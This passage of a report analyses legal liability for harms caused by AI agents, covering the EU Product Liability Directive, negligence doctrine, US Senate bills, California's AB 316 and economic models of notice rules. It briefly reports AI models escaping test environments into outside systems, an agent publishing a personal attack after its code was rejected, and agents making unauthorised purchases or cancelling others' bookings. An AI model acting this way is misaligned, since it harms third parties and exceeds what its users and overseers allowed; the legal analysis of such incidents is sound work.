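Lawfare's alternative is shared residual liability. If one frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the others would cover the shortfall. This would raise more money for victims and give rival developers a reason to watch one another. It would also make careful companies pay for a competitor's recklessness.

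Insurance could help with ordinary accidents by rewarding precautions before any lawsuit. An insurer might, for example, charge a developer less if its agents confirm payments. But insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and the record for agents is short. A single bad update could also produce claims from every customer on the same day. The institute accepts in its own summary that some frontier AI failures would exceed what any insurer could absorb. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different AI harms need different rules, and that the available insurance should inform how much liability is reasonable. On that view, strict liability is easier to defend for unauthorised purchases, where losses are small and frequent, than its association with catastrophes suggests.

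### The European Union's version

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including software that runs in the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, when the directive begins to cover new products. If a country misses the deadline, a victim suing a developer there would generally have to rely on the older national law, under which it was unclear whether software was a product.

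The directive does not require victims to prove fault, but they must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can be expected to use the product, how it interacts with other products and whether it can keep learning after its release. They judge the product rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer that tested its product thoroughly can still be liable. However, a person hurt by a product that met the Article 7 standard cannot recover damages under the directive. It is not yet clear how much safety people are entitled to expect from AI agents, because agents are widely known to behave unpredictably at times.

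The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. By contrast, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that under the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, breaking a safety rule would be conclusive proof of a defect. The directive's rules answer much of the complaint that laboratories hold the evidence, while still requiring a defect.

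Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software updates within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. This matters for agents, whose developers often change the underlying model after release. If a developer's January update makes an agent start deleting files, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the version it sold in December was safe.

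Another defence protects a manufacturer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can limit this defence, so the result may vary between countries. The defence could excuse some first harms from novel agent behaviour. But it depends on what anyone could have discovered, so it is much harder to satisfy than a rule based on what the company had been told.

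The directive's largest gap for agents is in the losses it covers. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. If an agent wiped someone's family photographs, they could claim the cost of recovering them, but a business could not claim for an erased customer database. Fowler could not recover his $31.43 either, because his loss was purely financial. *Acting with AI* describes another financial loss, in which an agent asked to arrange a speaking slot at Davos agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and its user ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros. He too would have to rely on contract law, consumer law or negligence.

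## The case for negligence

Negligence is the default rule for accidental harm in American law, as Herbosch explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), and stricter product rules apply only in particular cases. Negligence falls between the other two rules because a company pays only if it was careless, but can owe money even for a first harm.

### The four elements

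A victim has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Suppose an agent like Bird's cancels a stranger's hospital appointment to get its user an earlier one, and the stranger's illness gets worse while she waits for a new date.

**Duty.** Courts usually find a duty when a company's own conduct creates a risk of physical injury, so the patient probably has a claim. They are much more reluctant to find one when a stranger loses only money. If the agent had cancelled a shopkeeper's delivery slot, the shopkeeper might recover nothing, even if the developer had been careless.

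**Breach.** The company breached its duty if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. For an agent, most of the argument would be about four kinds of work:

- **Testing:** whether the developer tried the agent on a booking system with weak controls, where it had a chance to cheat
- **Permissions:** whether the agent could change other people's records without asking its user
- **Monitoring:** whether anyone, or any automatic alert, would have noticed agents cancelling strangers' appointments
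- **Complaints:** whether staff read the hospital's email, tried to reproduce the fault and restricted the agent while they worked on a repair

Deployers and users owe care too, each for the part they control.

**Causation.** The patient must show that the carelessness caused her harm, which is difficult if a well-tested agent might have done the same thing. Herbosch suggests borrowing "loss of chance" from medical malpractice law. Suppose her loss is $100,000 and proper testing would have caught the fault 40% of the time. Under the usual standard she gets nothing, because testing would probably have missed the fault. Under loss of chance she gets 40% of that, or $40,000.

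**Damage.** Her worsened illness qualifies. Annoyance at having to rebook normally would not.

### How a complaint changes what care requires

Courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Learned Hand, an American judge who used it in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

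Suppose a developer could make its agent ask permission before changing anyone else's booking, at a cost of $200,000 a year, partly because some customers dislike extra prompts and leave. Before release, the developer reasonably estimates a 10% chance that the agent will cancel strangers' appointments during the year and do $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, which is less than the cost of the prompt, so leaving it out is not negligent. Then two hospitals report cancellations. The probability of further harm is now close to 100%, the expected harm is close to $1 million, and the developer is negligent if it changes nothing. The reports may also make the precaution cheaper, because engineers who know exactly what went wrong might be able to block that one action for $50,000.

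Negligence therefore already achieves much of what a notice rule is meant to achieve, but it can also make the developer liable before anyone complains. If the developer should have estimated the original risk at 30%, the expected harm was $300,000 and it should have added the prompt before release. Warnings can also come from any source, including a competitor's accident. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, other developers running similar tests would have difficulty arguing that such an escape was unforeseeable. A rule that counted only complaints about a company's own agents would exclude that warning.

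A constructive knowledge standard can hold a company responsible for harm it avoided learning about. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that its models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed and so could not have sent a notice. In a negligence case, those two could argue that a reasonable company would have read the transcripts sooner. If a court agreed, Anthropic could not excuse itself by saying it had not read them. The court would have to decide how much reading is reasonable when agents produce far more records than people can check.

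### Why supporters think existing law can cope

Herbosch argues that people tend to see each new technology as so exceptional that it needs its own legal regime, and that today's agents are more like ordinary products than they appear. Developers can warn users about what an agent does badly, and negligence also applies to users who know the risks. If a doctor knows an AI tool's error rate and treats a patient based only on its output, Herbosch thinks it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable.

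The standard can also rise without new legislation. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although most of the industry did not supply them. Some equivalent equipment already exists for agents. *Acting with AI* notes that the coding tools Claude Code and Codex can require approval before an agent runs certain commands or uses the network. As such controls spread, a developer that leaves them out will have a harder time persuading a court that it took reasonable care.

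A negligence rule gives careful companies some protection, and so a reason to invest in safety before release. Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on hacking law, recommend recording every decision to relax a safeguard, along with the risks considered and who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against an accusation of recklessness. It could also help against a negligence claim, though a court would have to check that the company had acted on its analysis.

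Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers for serious injuries and deaths tied to AI cyber incidents, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

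Herbosch trusts existing law to adapt, but he doesn't rely on negligence alone either. He thinks it gives developers too little incentive to make AI safe, partly because victims struggle to prove their cases. He would keep negligence mainly for users who understand the risks, and would treat poor training data like a manufacturing flaw, for which producers are strictly liable.

### The Trump administration and the gap in hacking law

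The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new AI rules, an approach that relies heavily on negligence. Judges in each state develop most negligence law, case by case, so the administration cannot set the standard of care by itself. It has instead encouraged voluntary commitments and directed prosecutors to use current law. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding", as Roll Call reports. An executive order in June had told the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that the order created no new grounds for a lawsuit.

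The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both prosecutions and civil suits, but Congress wrote it with human hackers in mind. Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations:

- A user tells an agent to break into a computer. The agent is a tool, and the user's intent is enough.
- A user gives a vague task to an agent known to be good at hacking, and it breaks in. A court might ask whether the intrusion was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part. It could also find "wilful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the facts, and which the law can treat as knowledge.
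- An agent breaks in although nobody intended or expected it. Intent is then very hard to prove, unless the company had ignored earlier warnings or switched off its safeguards.

A complaint can therefore matter even in criminal law, because it is harder to claim surprise the second time.

Cohen and colleagues think the gap is narrower. They argue that a CFAA provision on recklessly causing damage could apply to a company that disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to an outside network. However, the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness about the damage is not enough if the access was unintended. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

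They also cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. But Morris had written the program to get into other people's machines. That intention is harder to find in a developer that meant its agent to stay inside a test.

Negligence avoids this problem because it does not require intent. California's suit against OpenAI also concentrates on safeguards and foreseeability.

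### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the gap by amending the CFAA with their AI Agent Accountability Act. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's separate tests for developers and for operators, the people or businesses that put an agent to work. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Both would face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy said executives could go to jail.

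The developer's test combines negligence with constructive knowledge of what the agent can do. It would not require anyone to have reported an earlier break-in. A leading developer that measures its models' hacking skills before release could hardly deny knowing about them, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The operator's test is closer to a notice rule. A business that had received a complaint about an earlier intrusion would have a weak defence, while one that never checked what its agents were doing might escape liability unless a court found wilful blindness. Treating operators and developers differently may be justified, since a small business usually knows much less about a model than its developer does. But the operator's test gives large deployers less reason to read their logs.

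Before the bill came out, Hawley himself described it differently, saying it would make AI companies liable for "reckless design", according to Roll Call. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than a failure to use reasonable safeguards, so the final wording affects how easily companies can be held liable.

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the legislation. Hawley's press release of 1 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, says that they "announced" it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to introduce it. If they did introduce it, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The legislation would cover only hacking,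 so it would not help someone whose agent bought the wrong thing.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is much broader. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. It faces the same January deadline. The bill would let victims, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue in federal court over harm from almost any AI system. It counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which would help the shopkeeper in the earlier example. A victim could win against a developer by proving any of the following, along with causation:

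1. The developer was careless in designing the system.
2. The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express promise.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Design and warning claims are both negligence claims. To win a design claim, the victim must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. To win a warning claim, she must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

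The fourth is the strict liability route, under which the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". How much it would add depends on what "defective" means, and the bill doesn't set out a separate test for this route. Herbosch explains that American courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects and ask whether the product could reasonably have been made safer. If courts used that test here, strict liability would be close to negligence.

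The bill also leaves unclear whether complaints that arrive after release count. It judges a design as of the time of "sale or distribution", and a developer's knowledge of risks as of the time the product left its control. Those dates work for a product like a toaster, which leaves its maker's control when it is sold, but an agent that runs on its developer's servers may never leave the developer's control. A court could treat each new session as a distribution and consider every earlier complaint, or it could fix the date at the original release and disregard the complaints. A sentence imposing a continuing duty to respond to known faults would remove the doubt.

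Deployers would face less liability. The bill treats them as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, though they may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A deployer that ignored complaints about an unmodified agent might owe nothing under the bill, and its victims would have to turn to state law. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, state law would survive wherever it did not conflict with the Act. The Act would also apply to harm done before its enactment, as long as the victim sued afterwards. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

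### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. The state approved the law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

A developer might argue that an agent's unexpected choice broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's deliberate act sometimes can. AB 316 rules out that argument, but the developer could still argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

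### Foreseeability and proof

The law usually asks only whether the type of harm was foreseeable, so much depends on how broadly a court describes the type. Few people would have predicted that an agent would cancel a patient's appointment because of a particular software flaw, but it is much easier to predict that an agent with access to a booking system will sometimes do things its user did not authorise. *Acting with AI* discusses Anat Lior's argument that courts should use the broader description. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide the blame among a developer, a deployer and a user.

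The AI LEAD Act addresses part of the problem by counting "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design. A developer could not argue that a surprising behaviour was not part of the design, but the victim would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable.

Victims struggle to prove their case because the company holds the logs. Herbosch notes that the EU considered but dropped a rule that courts would presume causation once a victim had proved fault and harm. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind. *Acting with AI* would go further when records are missing or selectively kept. A court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case, or make the company prove that it was not at fault, so companies would have much less to gain from keeping poor records.

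### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

*Acting with AI* also tries to make the standard of care less vague, with a "Reasonable Agent" standard that has four requirements. Two of them, approval before high-risk actions and tamper-evident logs, would have helped with Operator's purchase of eggs. The third requires an agent to show how certain it is and where its information comes from when it gives advice that someone may rely on. The fourth is "runtime grounding", which means checking during a long task that the agent is still doing what the user wanted. For instance, a developer could limit how many actions an agent takes before it checks in, or make it renew its permissions.

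The paper applies the standard to an incident from February 2026. A software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The operator had reportedly told the agent to find bugs and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. Under the standard, the developer or deployer could be liable for letting an agent publish damaging claims about a real person without review. The operator's share of the liability would depend on how much freedom it knowingly gave the agent and whether it had ignored warning signs. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode accepts more responsibility, but that does not excuse a design that lets an agent make up accusations.

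A court can check fairly easily whether an agent had an approval step, without judging how the model works. It is less clear that the step would protect anyone. The paper acknowledges that users may come to approve confirmation prompts without thinking, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions. The four requirements also don't include a duty to handle complaints. A developer could meet all four and still ignore a hospital's email, so the standard would work better with an explicit duty to investigate and respond.

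It also moves away from negligence in the hardest cases. If the logs show that an agent abandoned its user's goal and pursued another, the paper would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The user would not be liable, because the paper compares such an agent to an employee who leaves work on an errand of his own, for which the employer is not responsible.

Even under a perfectly clear standard, the patients in the booking example would bear the expected $100,000 of harm that the developer reasonably decided not to prevent. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund may serve victims better when evidence is unavailable or the company at fault cannot pay.

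## What each rule leads a company to do: a worked comparison

Economists compare liability rules by working out how much a company would spend on safety under each, assuming that it does whatever costs it least. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends x on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

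x + p(x)h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm.

Under strict liability the company pays for its own care and for every accident, so its costs are also x + p(x)h and it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Negligence can produce the same result. If courts set the standard of care at that level, a company that meets the standard pays only for its care. A company that spends less also pays for its accidents, which costs it more overall, and a company that spends more gets nothing in return.

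The two rules lead a company to act differently when a court cannot see how careful the company was. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to calculate the best level of care and find out what the company did. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't readily observe that, so negligence law gives the driver little reason to do it, but a strictly liable driver has a reason to check because avoiding an accident saves money. A developer's testing can be almost as hard for a court to observe.

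### An agent with a possible defect

Shavell compares only strict liability and negligence, but the same method works for a notice rule. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that books appointments. All the figures here are invented.

- There is a 50% chance that the agent has a defect that makes it cancel strangers' bookings. Testing costs $2 million and cuts that chance to 10%.
- A defect does $0.3 million of harm a day.
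- The first complaint arrives on day 20. A fix takes two days and costs $0.5 million.
- If the developer ignores the complaint, the harm continues for 100 days after it.

Fixing the defect is clearly worthwhile, because ignoring the complaint would mean another $30 million of harm. With a prompt fix, a defect does 22 days of harm, or $6.6 million, and the repair brings the total cost to $7.1 million. The expected cost to society is therefore:

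- with testing: $2m + (10% × $7.1m) = $2.71m
- without testing: 50% × $7.1m = $3.55m

Testing saves society $0.84 million on average. The next table shows what the developer itself expects to pay if it fixes any defect promptly.

| Rule | With testing | Without testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.71m | $3.55m | Tests and fixes |
| Notice rule | $2.05m | $0.25m | Fixes but does not test |
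| Negligence, if courts always detect missing tests | $2.05m | $3.55m | Tests and fixes |
| Negligence, if courts detect them half the time | $2.05m | $1.90m | Fixes but does not test |

Under the notice rule in the table, the developer owes nothing for harm that occurs before it completes a prompt fix. This gives it a strong reason to respond to the complaint, since it would otherwise owe $30 million. But if it responds promptly, a defect costs it only the $0.5 million repair, so spending $2 million on testing would save it just $0.2 million in expected repairs. It therefore has no financial reason to test, and without testing victims bear an expected $3.3 million of harm. Charging the developer for harm during the two days of repair would make little difference, because its expected costs would be $0.55 million without testing and $2.11 million with it.

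Under negligence, a developer that tested has taken reasonable care and pays only for the tests and any repair. A developer that skipped the tests expects to pay $0.25 million for repairs, plus $3.3 million multiplied by the chance that a court detects the omission. Skipping the tests is cheaper if that chance is below about 55%.

That threshold assumes that a negligent developer pays for all the harm. Tests would have missed one in five of the defects in untested agents. If a court reduced damages by a fifth for that reason, using the loss-of-chance approach that Herbosch suggests, the threshold would rise to about 68%.

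Courts could catch more developers by holding missing records against them, as *Acting with AI* proposes, or they could award higher damages. Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *liability for accidents*, explains that when injurers only sometimes have to pay, setting damages at the harm divided by the probability of paying restores the full expected liability. If courts caught 30% of developers that skipped the tests, this would raise the award from $6.6 million to $22 million. Any award above $12 million would be enough to make testing worthwhile here, because a developer that tests avoids negligence liability entirely. But courts also sometimes find careful companies liable by mistake, and higher awards could then lead developers to spend more on testing than it is worth.

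### How the date of the complaint changes the answer

Testing is worth less if complaints come quickly. If the complaint arrives on day N, a defect costs society, in millions of dollars:

0.3 × (N + 2) + 0.5

On day 13 this comes to $5 million. Testing lowers the chance of a defect by 40 percentage points, so it saves $2 million on average, which equals its cost. If the complaint comes any earlier, skipping the tests is better for society, and the notice rule leads to the right result. With a complaint on day 5, for example, the expected cost to society is $1.3 million without testing and $2.26 million with it.

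Strict liability also leads the developer to skip the tests in that case, and the developer pays the victims $2.1 million if there is a defect. But a strictly liable developer would change its decision if it expected complaints to come later. Under the notice rule, it would skip the tests even if it expected the first complaint on day 50, even though skipping them would then cost society an extra $4.44 million. The notice rule therefore works best for faults that victims notice quickly, such as an unwanted charge that triggers an alert on the customer's phone. It works much less well when victims don't suspect the agent, such as when a patient assumes that a clerk cancelled her appointment.

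Now suppose the defect does all its harm at once. The agent wipes a clinic's records, causing $6.6 million of harm, and there is nothing left to fix. The expected cost to society is $2.66 million with testing and $3.3 million without. Under the notice rule, the developer pays $2 million if it tests and nothing if it doesn't, so it has no financial reason to test. Strict liability still leads it to test. Negligence does so only if courts detect a failure to test more than about 61% of the time.

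### The incentive not to look

So far the developer has waited for someone else to find the defect. Suppose it could spend $0.2 million reading the agent's logs and would then find any defect on day 5. The best plan for society is now to read the logs and skip the tests, at an expected cost of $1.5 million. Doing both would cost $2.46 million. A strictly liable developer would choose the cheaper plan, because it pays for every day of harm.

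Under a rule based on actual knowledge, the developer would not read the logs, because reading them would raise its expected costs from $0.25 million to $0.45 million. The repair costs $0.5 million whether the developer learns of the defect on day 5 or day 20, and other people bear the $4.5 million of harm done between those days.

When a defect may never draw a complaint, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the victims never discover that an agent cancelled their bookings. A developer that doesn't read the logs expects to spend $0.15 million on repairs. If it reads them, it has to repair every defect it finds, at an expected $0.25 million, so it would refuse to read the logs even if reading them were free.

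Early internet law created a similar problem. In 1991 a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a user's post because it neither knew nor had reason to know that the post was defamatory. In 1995 another court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable even without such knowledge because it exercised editorial control. In a 2023 economic model of online platforms, James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang show that when moderating exposes a platform to liability in this way, the platform may make more money by giving up moderation entirely. Section 230 allowed platforms to moderate without taking on that liability.

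Constructive knowledge also corrects the incentive, by treating the developer as knowing about the defect on day 5 if a reasonable company would have read the logs. A prompt fix would have ended the harm on day 7, so the developer owes $4.5 million for the harm from then until day 22. Leaving the logs unread now costs it an expected $2.5 million, while reading them costs $0.45 million. Reading costs so little compared with the harm that the developer would do it even if courts caught only about 9% of developers that didn't.

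*Operational Agency* (2026) makes a good case that a developer that ignores its logs is more at fault than the tugboat owners without radios, because it already has the warning signs. But a duty to read logs leaves the developer free to skip tests before release. If the law also treated the developer as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have found, the notice rule would in effect become a negligence rule.

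Strict liability can lead a company to investigate too much or too little. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee studies harm that nobody can discover until some consumers have suffered it. A strictly liable seller may then test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public finds out. It may also test too little because it fears that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. Correcting both problems would take punitive damages tailored to the circumstances, and Lee finds that immunity for the unknowable harm can be simpler and efficient.

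This is probably the best economic argument for excusing first harms, but it covers only harms that were unknowable. In the booking example, testing would have prevented four out of five defects.

### False complaints

The example assumes that every complaint is accurate and costs the developer nothing to check. Grimmelmann and Zhang drop that assumption. In their model, a platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful, and it can leave the item up, remove it or pay to investigate. An accurate notice helps because the victim has already done much of the investigating.

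However, victims can also send notices without investigating. If they complain about everything, their complaints no longer help the platform tell harmful items from harmless ones, but the platform is still legally on notice of every item. It then faces the same incentives as under strict liability. This is a practical concern because copyright owners often send notices after little or no checking.

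A developer of agents could face the same problem. If it received 60 mistaken complaints and spent $50,000 investigating each, it would spend $3 million, more than the tests cost. Grimmelmann and Zhang suggest making false notices expensive for the sender, or requiring notices to include specific evidence that makes them cheaper to check.

Another model, *efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*, covers both filtering before publication and complaints afterwards. In it, the platform's filter and the copyright owner's monitoring system both make mistakes. The efficient solution gives copyright owners a reason to consider fair use before they complain, and removes the safe harbour for platforms that take material down promptly. The booking example suggests why removing the safe harbour would help, since a company that can escape liability by responding quickly has little reason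 to invest in prevention.

### Benefits to other people

The example also leaves out benefits to other people. Because the developer doesn't receive those benefits, strict liability can lead it to withdraw a useful product. This loss shrinks if the developer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose an agent receives 100 similar requests. Ten will each do $60 of harm to a stranger, but the developer can't tell which ten. Each request earns the developer $4 and brings society $8 of benefit in total.

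If the developer accepted all 100 requests, society would gain $800 and suffer $600 of harm, for a net gain of $200. But a strictly liable developer would earn $400 and pay $600, so it would refuse them all. If it could spend $1 per request to find out whether each was harmful, it would check all 100, accept the 90 harmless ones and make $260, and society's net gain would be $620.

Grimmelmann and Zhang find that strict liability leads to too much blocking only if the company misses out on some of the benefit it creates and also cannot tell harmful cases from harmless ones without cost. Accurate notices help the company tell them apart, which counts in favour of a notice rule. They help less with agents than with stored files, because a report about one action does not show which future requests will go wrong.

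### Harmful customers

The harm may come from the businesses a company serves rather than from the company's own design. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that serves both safe and harmful businesses. If the harmful businesses have to pay in full for the harm they do, they stay away and the platform need not be held liable. If they cannot pay, holding the platform liable gives it a reason to screen them out or charge a price that deters them.

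The platform should not always pay for all the remaining harm. On a hypothetical platform for agents, a safe deployer makes $20 from each job and has a 10% chance of doing $100 of harm to a stranger. A harmful deployer makes $30 a job but has a 50% chance of doing the same harm. Neither can pay any damages. The platform charges $20 a job, the most that safe deployers will pay.

Each job by a harmful deployer costs society $20, which is the $50 of expected harm minus the deployer's $30 benefit. With no liability, the platform makes $20 from that job and has no reason to screen. With full liability, it loses $30, which is more than society loses, so it spends too much on screening. If it has to pay $80 of each $100 loss, it loses $20, the same as society, so it has the right incentive to screen.

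No court could measure these figures precisely enough to set damages at 80%. The more useful result is that a developer's liability matters most when the deployer or user who did wrong cannot pay. A notice rule could make the developer remove a harmful deployer after a complaint, but it gives the developer no reason to screen deployers beforehand.

### Reputation

A developer may test its agent to protect its reputation, whatever the law requires. Under the notice rule in the booking example, the developer would run the tests if it expected each defect to cost more than $4.5 million in lost business. A company with many cautious corporate customers might well expect to lose that much.

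Customers can punish poor safety only if they see it and care about it. In Hua and Spier's version of the model for online shops, liability is unnecessary if buyers can observe the platform's safety efforts and take all of the harm into account, but it becomes useful if they cannot see those efforts or if the harm falls on other people. Bird's agent harmed another gym customer, and a user who wants a place in a class may even prefer an agent that pushes ahead. *Foundations for Platform Liability*, an article on the economics of platform immunity, disputes the assumption that market incentives are enough to make platforms police bad actors. It also rejects the idea that liability inevitably has harmful chilling effects.

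### Precautions by victims and other companies

The example assumes that only the developer can prevent harm, but a hospital could also help by asking patients to confirm before it accepts a cancellation. Shavell notes that victims who always receive full compensation have no financial reason to take care. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who was careless. With that defence, strict liability can give both sides a reason to take the right precautions.

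A notice rule already gives victims a strong reason to protect themselves, because they bear the first harm. It also encourages them to complain quickly, which matters when each day costs $0.3 million. But many victims can do little to protect themselves. The gym customer could not repair the booking software, and a patient may not know that an agent can cancel her appointment.

Other companies may be able to help prevent an accident, but Shavell points out that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes one party can prevent it alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce the risk, any party with no liability is likely to invest too little in prevention. In its example, a human supervisor is liable for approving an agent's last step, but the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

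## Do companies act on notices? The copyright record

Copyright law has the longest record of how companies respond to notices, because section 512 of the Copyright Act has been in force since 1998. YouTube removed reported videos within days, but the internet provider Cox received well over 100,000 notices and disconnected almost nobody. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Cox owed nothing for its customers' infringement, which removed much of the legal pressure to act on notices.

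### How section 512 works

Section 512 has separate safe harbours for four kinds of service: carrying internet traffic, making temporary copies to speed up delivery, hosting users' material, and linking to material as search engines do. Ochoa points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that a company that only provides internet access does not have to follow the takedown procedure. It has nothing to take down, because the customer has already copied the work by the time a notice arrives.

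Under the procedure, a host does not have to decide who is right. The host removes the material after a valid notice and usually restores it after a counter-notice. If the uploader sues over a good-faith removal, the statute protects the host.

A host can lose the safe harbour even if it answers every notice, for example by profiting directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, or by having no working policy for repeat infringers. Every service that wants protection, including an internet provider, must adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". Congress did not say how many complaints make someone a repeat infringer. The requirement to have this policy is more relevant to AI agents than takedown is.

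The penalty for a false notice is weak. Senders swear only that they have authority to act, not that the claim of infringement is true, and only a knowing lie leads to damages. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But the court held that a sincere belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable.

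### What YouTube had to know

*Viacom v. YouTube* was about videos that nobody had reported. Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007. YouTube had a good record of acting on notices. When Viacom sent it a list of about 100,000 videos that February, it removed nearly all of them by the next business day. But its staff knew that a lot of other material on the site infringed copyright, and Viacom argued that YouTube should lose its safe harbour because of this knowledge.

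In 2012 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a host must know about specific infringing material before it has to act. Ochoa explains that if general knowledge were enough, a host would have to search its site for infringement, which section 512 does not require. The court held that the "red flag" condition, which covers facts that make infringement apparent, also requires knowledge about specific material. A host has actual knowledge if it actually believes that a particular clip infringes, and red-flag knowledge if it knows facts that would make the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. An employee who notices a complete, recent episode of a Viacom show on a stranger's account has probably seen a red flag about that episode, but an internal estimate that most of the site's television clips are pirated is not a red flag about any particular clip.

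The court added that a host cannot protect itself through wilful blindness. A year earlier, in the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court had defined a company as wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. When the YouTube case went back to the trial judge, he found no wilful blindness to specific clips and ruled for YouTube again. The companies settled in 2014.

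These standards would suit AI agents badly. Suppose a developer's tests show that one shopping task in 10,000 ends in an unauthorised purchase. That is the most useful safety figure the developer has, but under the YouTube standard it is only general knowledge. The developer could run a million tasks, expect about 100 unauthorised purchases, and have no duty to act until it learned of a particular one. Leaving its logs unread would not make it wilfully blind unless it suspected a particular unauthorised purchase and deliberately avoided confirming it. A notice rule for agents would work better if knowing about a type of fault were enough to create a duty to act.

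### How Cox handled 163,148 notices

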